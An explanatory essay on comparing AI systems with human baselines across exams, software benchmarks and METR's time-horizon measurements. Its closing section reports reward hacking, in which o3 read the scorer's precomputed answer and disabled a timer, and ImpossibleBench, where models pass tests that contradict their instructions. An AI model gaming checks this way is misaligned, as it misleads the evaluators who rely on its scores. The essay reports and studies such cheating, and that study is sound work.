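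A month after an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, AI systems fell short of leading mathematicians in First Proof's research-level test of June 2026. The two results are compatible because a model can occasionally solve a problem that everyone else has failed to solve and still fail many questions that a specialist can answer.

The autumn results came from newer models, so the June scores no longer describe the best systems, which would probably do considerably better on the same questions. It is hard to tell how much better from the autumn announcements, because most of them report only successes. The October release did count its failures, but there is no human success rate to compare with its 9%. Comparing that model with people would require giving it and a group of mathematicians the same new questions, which neither had seen and which the model had no part in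 choosing.

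## Exams with an answer key and a human score

An exam can give people and models the same questions and grade both against the same answer key. Exams are the cheapest way to compare the two and probably the most common. The human score is usually the weak part of the comparison. A developer can run a model on thousands of questions overnight, but somebody has to find, pay and supervise human participants, so there may be only a dozen of them, or none.

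| Test | People measured | Their score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | experts in each question's field | about 70% | 85–88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (over 100 academic subjects) | none reported | none | 48.4% (Gemini 3) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | members of the public | about 60% | above 60% since early 2026 |
| Month-end accounting | 12 licensed accountants | about 37% | 100% (Claude Opus 5) |
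| Dutch word puzzles | 9 native speakers | 49.5–61.0% | 88.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Civic information | 5 people with search engines | 92.67% | 77.33% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

### The people behind the scores

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Romero and colleagues give the figures in the table. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 and describe the gains on GPQA as nearly saturated, so newer models have little room left to improve. The experts' 70% is a demanding baseline because each expert answered questions only in their own field and would do much worse on the whole exam, which a model has to take.

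Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that introduced the exam, gives scores for models but not for people. GPT-4o got 2.7% and GPT-5 got 25.3%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Gemini 3. Models have improved considerably since then.

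A human score on this exam has no obvious meaning. If every contributor answered their own questions, together they would get nearly everything right. One person sitting the whole exam would probably do little better than guessing, which earns at most about 5%, since 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options. A model at 48.4% is therefore almost certainly ahead of any individual and behind the contributors as a group, though nobody has measured either human score.

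The same ambiguity affects ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. The set includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved within two tries. The test-takers as a group therefore score 100%, while a typical test-taker scored about 60%. A model that scores 80% does better than the typical test-taker but worse than the group.

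The accountants' 37% comes from Barton (2026), *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*. Barton works at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tasks for testing and training AI. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. Each worked without AI through four month-end closes, in which a company settles its accounts for the month. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts, finished each in under ten minutes and scored 100% every time. It cost $0.21 for each scoring criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

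The 37% reflects the scoring as much as the accountants' ability. Mercor had adapted the tasks from a benchmark designed to stump models, whose writers had added easily missed details that affected later figures. When a result depends on many figures, a modest difference in accuracy on each one produces a large difference in score. If there are ten, an accountant who finds each one 90% of the time will find all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10), while a model that is right 99% of the time will find all ten 90% of the time. The task writers had expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous experience of the company. The study is good evidence that Opus 5 is better at finding and combining figures in unfamiliar files, and Barton doesn't claim more than that.

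The Dutch puzzles are a cleaner comparison. Each gives three clues to different meanings of one word, such as *advocaat*, which is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave the same 200 puzzles to models and to nine native speakers, and counted only exact matches. Two of the speakers answered every puzzle and got 49.5% and 61.0%, while the other seven divided the set among them and got 51.5%. Each puzzle therefore had three human attempts, and at least one was right on 157 puzzles, or 78.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.8% without internet access, so it would have beaten a team of three who always recognised when one of them had the right answer.

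### How to build a fair human baseline

Researchers criticised human scores before current models existed. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined claims that models had surpassed people on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two popular tests of language understanding. They found that serious limitations in the tests affected the comparison with people, and recommended fairer and more transparent tests. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines that still found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answering different questions, and scores with no measure of uncertainty.

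The sample should match the claim, so twelve licensed accountants are a better test of a claim about accounting than a thousand students would be. A sample this small can also be enough if the difference is large. If the accountants' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 21% to 53%, still far below the model's 100%.

The human score also depends on whether people have a reason to try. Van Noord and Voors used volunteers, who may enjoy word puzzles but had nothing to lose by giving up on a hard one. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), which compares simulated and real people on reasoning questions, recruited adults through Prolific and paid them the site's recommended hourly rate. An hourly rate is fair to participants, but they earn the same for a careless answer as for a careful one. A bonus for each correct answer would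 make the score a better measure of what people can do when they try.

People and models should have the same tools and time, or the report of the result should say how they differed. They differed in *CIVI*, where Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked for civic information, such as fees, deadlines and eligibility for public services, in Canada, the United States and Australia. The five people could use any search engine for as long as they liked, while the models were limited to one search service, three rounds of searching and ten pages. Liu and colleagues trace 72.1% of the errors across ten models to problems in retrieving information, so looser limits might have closed part of the gap.

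People and models should also answer the same questions and be scored the same way. Each civic question has eight options, one or more of which are right, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the right ones. Giving only the people partial credit would have inflated their score. Liu and colleagues scored both by the same rule, and they report the best model's score on the 150 questions that people answered as well as on all 4,097.

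A baseline also needs a margin of error, for the people as well as for the model. Liu and colleagues' figures are enough to estimate one:

- The people averaged 92.67%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. With five people, the standard error of the average is 3.1/√5, or 1.4 points.
- The model got 116 of 150 questions right, or 77.33%. Its standard error is √(0.7733 × 0.2267 / 150), or 3.4 points.
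- The gap is 15.3 points, and its standard error is √(1.4² + 3.4²), or 3.7 points.
- The 95% confidence interval is 15.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about 8 to 23 points.

People were therefore clearly better under these conditions, although the size of their lead is uncertain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of questions, so recruiting more people would hardly narrow the interval. The calculation does not account for the possibility that these 150 questions happened to suit the people, but allowing as much as possible for that lowers the bottom of the interval only to about 7 points. A statistician who had the answers given to each question could probably narrow the interval, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

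The result shows that a model can score lower than ordinary people on a test with a clear answer key when the main difficulty is finding the right page. It doesn't establish that people still lead, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the strongest models.

### Two proposals for a common standard

Each of these tests has its own group of people, which makes it hard to compare one result with another. Burnell and colleagues, whose protocol Google DeepMind published in March 2026, want to use one broad sample for everything. The protocol has three steps. Evaluators first test a system on tasks covering ten faculties:

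- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

The sample of adults with an upper secondary education then does the same tasks. Finally, the evaluators draw up a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, which might be 99% for memory but only 30% for learning. Burnell and colleagues would treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness.

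They want the tasks to be private, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results. They list three sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended faculty, and the randomness in a model's answers. Their profiles are hypothetical, and they say good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Romero and colleagues start with tests that people have already taken, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. It also estimates what share of the world's people could answer the question, taking account of age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. A smaller share means a higher difficulty level. On this common scale for the different abilities, current AI was further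 ahead of people in knowledge than in the other areas.

The two proposals compare machines with different groups of people. Suppose that 40% of adults with an upper secondary education can answer a question, but only 20% of the world's population can. On a base-10 scale, the question would be at level 0.4 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. The same correct answer therefore makes a model look more impressive when it is compared with the whole world. Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults because many real tasks need knowledge from formal education. Romero and colleagues object that the groups researchers usually test are unrepresentative, and want a scale that doesn't depend on which group was easiest to recruit.

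They also express a large lead differently. A percentage stops at 100, while Romero and colleagues' levels can keep rising. But at base 10, only one person in 100,000 could answer a level 5 question, and no ordinary sample is large enough to check that directly.

Burnell and colleagues' method would give stronger evidence, because the people in the comparison take the test. But it would cost much more, and Romero and colleagues' method could be applied to the many existing tests that have no human scores. Neither baseline would be much use to a company choosing between a model and an accountant, because most adults in either population have no training in accounting.

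### When the answer key is wrong

The accuracy of an exam score depends on the answer key being correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

A solver that answered all 99 questions correctly would score only 83/99, or 83.8%, because 16 of its answers would not match the key. Someone who saw only the score would mistakenly conclude that the solver had large gaps in its knowledge of physics.

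Errors in the key also make a lead look smaller. If the errors are spread evenly and a solver's mistakes don't match the key's, its score is about 0.838 times the share of questions it actually answers correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 79.6%, and an expert who is right 60% of the time would score 50.3%. The model's real lead of 35 points would appear as 29.

A score above 83.8% on the original key would be a warning sign. The solver could reach it only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, either because it had seen them before or because it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

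With only 99 questions, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 10% to 25%, which puts a perfect solver's score between 75% and 90%. The questions also aren't a random sample of the exam. Yeadon and colleagues chose text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and a specific answer, so the error rate may be quite different in history or biology. They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, needs a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The key uses 10 million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

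The organisers' selection method may have made wrong keys more common. They first gave each proposed question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. The 3% is only an illustration, since the real rate is unknown, and human reviewers would have caught some of the faulty questions.

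The exam's organisers invited corrections after its release, and Yeadon and colleagues reported the errors to them. A score marked against the original key may therefore not be comparable with one marked against a corrected version.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that a model can get an unrealistically high score by memorising them. If it has memorised a share *c* of the questions and can solve a share *a* of the rest, its score is

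*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

Contamination could account for part of the models' lead over experts on GPQA, whose questions have been public since 2023, but it would have to be extensive to account for all of it. On GPQA Diamond, a model that could solve 60% of the questions without memorisation would score 70%, enough to match the experts, if it had memorised a quarter of them. A model as good as the experts would have to memorise half the questions to reach 85%.

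Researchers can test for memorisation by changing details that shouldn't matter. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing the questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically. Such a shift could mean that the model had memorised the original wording or that its ability was real but fragile. Either way, the original score was a poor guide to how the model would do on a new question.

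Van Noord and Voors took the clues for their Dutch puzzles from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in the models' training data. To see how much this could help, they gave the clues to a simple program that searched the original Wikipedia descriptions of 2,087 possible answers. It picked the right word 69.0% of the time, more often than any of the people. GPT-5.6 Sol was not given this list, and van Noord and Voors had rewritten the clues, but it may still have remembered some of the descriptions. Remembering Wikipedia is arguably a fair way to solve a word puzzle, since people also rely on what they have read, but it is a different skill from working out an answer from the clues.

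People may also have seen the questions before, which gives them an advantage. *Imperfectly Imperfect* uses a well-known set of trick questions, of the kind that asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The answer is second, though first is tempting. The researchers checked for prior exposure more carefully than most people who test AI against humans. They asked participants whether they had seen each question, reported error rates separately for those who had and hadn't, and added new questions written for the study.

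Keeping the questions private makes contamination much less likely. Humanity's Last Exam holds back a separate set for this purpose, and in its published results it lists separately the models released after the public questions came out. But outsiders can't check a private answer key. Yeadon and colleagues could find the faulty physics answers because the questions were public. The independent auditor that Burnell and colleagues suggest is probably the best compromise, provided the auditor checks the answers as thoroughly as Yeadon and colleagues did.

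### Right once or right every time

Most exams ask each question once, so they don't show how often a model would fail if asked again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

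Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They grouped the final 544 questions into families of four closely related versions and gave them to 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some smaller and faster models did far worse, and one scored 18.6%.

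Two models with the same score on a single try can differ greatly in reliability. If both score 97%, one might always fail the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question. If a question counts only when a model answers it correctly on all four of four tries, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores 0.97^4, or 88.5%. With 20 tries, the second scores 54%.

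The two models need different remedies. Asking the second model three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 99.7%, but the first model would repeat its mistakes. A user could learn to avoid the questions the first model gets wrong if those questions have something in common. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' test solved problems from every family at least once, so they were capable of solving them but didn't do so every time.

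Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less on these questions than on text, probably because the extra reasoning relies on the model's initial reading of the image. A model that has missed a mug, for example, is unlikely to correct its count by reasoning for longer.

Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can do, but their headline results don't include a human score. People also make slips, especially when counting mugs over and over, so although a careful person would probably beat 92.4%, a bored one might not. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same versions of the tasks and repeated tries, with enough time between tries that they couldn't remember their previous answers.

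### What a high score measures

Even with a correct key, new questions and consistent answers, an exam may fail to measure the ability it is named after. This is the problem of construct validity. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how well it does on one mathematics test, because its ability determines whether it can do their taxes or teach their children.

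A person's good exam result can suggest strength in abilities the exam didn't test directly, because human abilities tend to go together. Psychologists use statistical methods to infer underlying abilities from patterns in test scores. Kearns applied such a method to the results of many language models and found that the main factor mostly reflected the models' size. Larger models did better on nearly everything, which made the tests appear to measure a single ability. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the estimated abilities were easier to interpret and predicted scores on other tests more accurately than an existing method based on scaling did. Researchers therefore can't assume that a test measures the same ability, for example reasoning, in a model as it does in people.

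Wu and colleagues provide evidence that progress on exams doesn't carry over equally to other tasks. They gave models 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, and measured how closely the models' average answers matched people's, with an *R*² of 1 being a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on video experiments, while two halves of the human participants matched each other at above 0.9. Newer models matched people better than older ones did, but the improvement was much slower than on GPQA or on tests of mathematics and programming.

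Many of the questions about blame have no right answer, so the experiments measure how closely a model's judgments match people's. A model could differ from the average person by being more sensible, so these results don't mean that models reason worse than people about blame. But predicting how people will judge a situation is useful, for example to a manager or a negotiator, and an excellent GPQA score is weak evidence that a model can do it.

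The accounting study has a narrower version of the problem. Its tasks require searching files, following instructions and noticing details, which are real parts of an accountant's job, but they don't require asking a client the right question or knowing how a particular company works. Barton says the tasks ended up testing what AI is best at, even though their writers were trying to find things it couldn't do.

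As models improve, test-writers have to write harder tasks to find any that models fail. Barton reports that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. Such a test can still measure something valuable, but anyone who takes it without that time and help will score low. A model that beats the human score may therefore have outperformed people only at a task that nobody would ask one person to do alone.

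## Software and long tasks scored by running the result

Exam tasks that take days are expensive to mark, except in software, where a computer can run the finished program and record what it does. The run takes about as long for a program written in three months as for one written in an afternoon. Researchers can therefore score people and machines on long projects without paying an expert to read every line.

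### How a running program earns a score

Software tasks are usually scored by running hidden tests. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests on open-source projects. A model gets the request and the code from just before the project's programmers addressed the request. After the model edits the code, a script runs the project's tests. The new code must pass the tests that the old code failed, and it must still pass the others, which catches a repair that breaks something else.

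Testers can also measure speed. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), 16 agents each tried to speed up 32 programs. Of the 512 results, 472 still gave correct output and 346 were also at least 1.25 times faster. Other tests check whether a program does what was asked. One project in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is to write a PHP interpreter, which is a program that runs scripts written in the programming language PHP. The reference solution to its first step has about 37,000 lines of code. A tester can run PHP scripts through a submitted interpreter and check the output without reading its code.

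Scoring a result by running it doesn't require a person to do the same task, and many software benchmarks have no human score. *OWE-Bench* scores each result on a scale from 0% for the starting program to 100% for an estimate of what current technology could achieve. According to its documentation, these are not percentages of human ability. ALE-Bench does have a human scale, because it uses old AtCoder contests and calculates where a program would have ranked among the contestants, according to Epoch AI.

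### Expert solutions as the human score

A cheaper way to compare AI with people is to run code that an expert has already written. A late-2026 test did this with 100 scientific programming tasks. Each agent started from a working program, had up to 12 hours to improve it using development data, and was then scored on hidden test cases. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 tasks, 72 of them by more than five points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat it on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61.

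Each system had only one run per task, but luck can't account for 86 wins out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 78% to 91%.

The 86 wins are hard to interpret because EconoTimes doesn't say who wrote the expert solutions, how long they took, or whether the writers were aiming for the highest possible score. If each solution had won a year-long competition, 86 wins would be extraordinary. If scientists had written them for their own research, many would have stopped once the program was good enough, and an agent with 12 hours and a score to maximise would have a large advantage. The result shows that Opus 5.5 can improve on a particular piece of expert code, but not that an expert given the same 12 hours and the same goal would lose.

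The origin of the human code is clearer in *FrontierCS 2* (2026), where most tasks use code released with computer science papers. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how researchers at Berkeley deleted each paper's main contribution from its code and left everything it depended on. The agents then had five hours, without internet access, to write something better than the deleted code. Opus 5.5 did so on 28 of the 48 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

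These authors knew their problems better than almost anyone, so this is a demanding comparison. But the agents started with much of the authors' work, including a well-posed problem and a code base already organized to suit a good solution. The paper may also have been in a model's training data.

In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build AI systems and testers compare them with systems built by people. The logs give some idea of how the agents win. On one task, training a language model from scratch, Opus 5.5 had its main run going after 44 minutes. It scheduled the training by elapsed time so that the last adjustments would shrink to zero just before the deadline. It also found quick measurements that tracked the final score and used them to guide its changes. A good engineer with a fixed deadline would work in much the same way, but people who build a system for their own use seldom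 have a deadline or a final score.

The percentages in these tests depend heavily on what counts as success. Opus 5, an earlier model than Opus 5.5, completed only 30.0% of the 70 scientific workflows in a Terminal-Bench test that requires a complete solution, whereas a program can beat an expert's score and still be far from perfect.

### People with the same AI assistant

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had people do the tasks under conditions close to those of the AI agent being tested. Each task is to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder interviews a customer, played by a language model, who gives details only when asked. The finished agent then has to handle new cases.

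Two people did each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the model Opus 4.8. The AI agent in the comparison also ran on Opus 4.8, so the test compared the model working alone with a person who could use it.

| Task | Two human attempts | Agent, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Turning customer calls into records | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
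| Finding policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Handling airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about customer data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Supporting bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agent trailed the stronger of two people on six of the seven tasks, but this comparison favors people because the better of two attempts is usually above average. If the agent and the people were equally good and their scores followed the same normal distribution, the better of two people would still beat the average of three agent attempts about 71% of the time, or on five tasks out of seven. When the two people's scores are averaged instead, people lead on four tasks and the agent on three, with overall averages of 0.58 for people and 0.54 for the agent. The agent's average leaves out failed attempts, which raises it slightly.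 Srivastava and colleagues conclude that neither side was consistently ahead, which seems right.

Much of the human lead comes from the invoice task, where the agent's three attempts varied widely. Opus 5 later scored 97% on that task even when only the worst of three attempts counted on each case, but 26% with a slightly different setup. People had a clearer advantage at finding out what the customer wanted, drawing out 83% of the requirements compared with 65% for the best model. Benchmarks that state everything in the instructions don't measure this skill.

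### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses people in a different way. It times them on each task and then asks how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled contractors with about five years' experience do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
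2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the attempts.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because *t* enters as a ratio, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds as going from ten to twenty.

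Two published points are enough to work out the whole curve. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.81. The curve then gives these lengths:

| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
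| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The time horizon at a 99% success rate is about 280 times shorter than at 50%. This matters to anyone who wants to leave a system unsupervised, because a system that fails half the time is not much use on its own.

The last two rows come from extending the curve, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could keep even a perfect system below 99%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. A single smooth curve therefore fits badly around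 the 9-minute mark. It also makes an improvement from 3 minutes to 30 look as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the second is much harder to achieve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work on its own, as many people have misread it. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The person is also assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the code well might need much less time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every task.

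Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reports that METR's original 2025 study found the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling faster since 2024, every 89 days. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

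### When tasks outlast the human timings

The interval is so wide because the models failed few of the tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model's horizon depends on the task length at which its success rate drops, and if the model does well on nearly everything, only a few long tasks show where that happens. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the estimates at the time. Solving one or two more of them would have raised a model's horizon noticeably, and a developer could have done that by training the model on similar problems. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

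The choice of tasks affects the estimates even below that limit. When METR (2026) added tasks to its collection in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR counts only successful attempts. If five people try a task and two give up after ten hours, the average of the other three makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR's contractors also have to learn their way around each task, which makes the horizons longer than they would be if measured against people doing the same work in their own jobs. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3,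 which for Opus 4.6 would mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, but the time it takes the horizon to double stays the same. That doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It would be wrong if the error in the human times grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

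METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. At these lengths, the horizon therefore compares a model with estimated human performance. Timing three experts on a three-month task instead would take nine months of skilled work for one point on the graph.

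### Less tidy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those that involve coordinating several streams of work in real time.

Size alone can make a task harder. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) combines software tasks into larger ones, and Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 80.4% at the narrowest scope to 17.3% at the widest. But large tasks aren't always hard. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents had to build whole code repositories from scratch. GPT-6 Astra passed every hidden test for 15 of 17 repositories and at least 96% of the tests for the other two.

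Agents do much worse when they have to keep extending their own code. The 69 projects in *Multi-step SWE* average about eight steps each, and agents get 10 to 60 hours for each project. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the projects. That is still far more than the roughly 1% expected for an eight-step project if every step had a 56.8% chance of passing, so the failures must be concentrated in certain projects.

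*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of untidiness more directly. It gave agents 60 scientific research projects and removed instructions while keeping the data and scoring the same. With a full procedure to follow, 18 combinations of model and software averaged 50.9 points out of 100. The average fell to 29.1 with only the name of the method, and to 26.6 with only the goal and the data. Choosing a method was therefore a smaller problem than turning it into working steps. Irrelevant extra information made no difference. Human scientists would presumably also do worse without a procedure, but nobody tested them, so it isn't clear that the drop is peculiar to machines.

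METR's November update included work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

Some AI companies have begun to estimate horizons for their own internal work, and their figures are much lower than METR's results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of ability and each company defines a task differently. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain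 by definitions alone.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Code that passes every test may still be unacceptable to an open-source project. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, has its own tests and documentation, and fits the rest of the project.

In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. None of the passing solutions was ready to merge. For a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests and would have rejected roughly half. That estimate is adjusted for inconsistency among maintainers, who also rejected some human solutions that their projects had accepted. The agents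 had no chance to respond to criticism, whereas human programmers routinely revise their work after a review. The results suggest that passing the tests overstated what these agents, which date from 2024 and 2025, could deliver in one attempt.

Some faults in SWE-bench raise scores and others lower them. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the successes of an agent based on GPT-4. In about a third of them, the solution was already in the bug report or its comments, and in nearly another third, the tests were too weak to show whether the repair was correct. Without these cases, the agent's success rate fell from 12.5% to 4.0%.

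OpenAI found the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had already screened. Early in 2026 its engineers audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious problems with the tests or the instructions in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole set, so a score much above 84% is a warning sign, as with a faulty answer key. The audit also found that the leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on this benchmark.

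Newer benchmarks include checks on their own tests. For each of the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the expert's solution has to score 100%, while the untouched code and a change that does nothing have to score zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the designers also wrote other correct solutions, as well as lazy and deliberately deceptive ones, and made sure that the scoring program could tell them apart. The program also applies rules based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%. The expert's 100% can't serve as a human score, because the designers built the scoring around that solution, and a second expert might well have scored lower.

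### Passing the test without doing the task

A model can also try to pass without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one case in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, the model searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the part of the timer that would have measured the work.

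In METR's tests, o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on the RE-Bench research problems but in only 0.7% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the scoring code there. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model could see.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more systematically by making tasks that can't be solved honestly. For *ImpossibleBench*, they changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of these tasks, adapted from SWE-bench. Hiding the tests from the model nearly eliminated the cheating. The rates for current models may be quite different, but the method would work just as well on them.

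Cheating of this kind would inflate AI scores relative to those of people, who rarely get the chance to tamper with the scoring and would usually expect to be disqualified for it. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and correct the scores. Its time horizons therefore depend partly on human judgement, even though a program scores most of the tasks.

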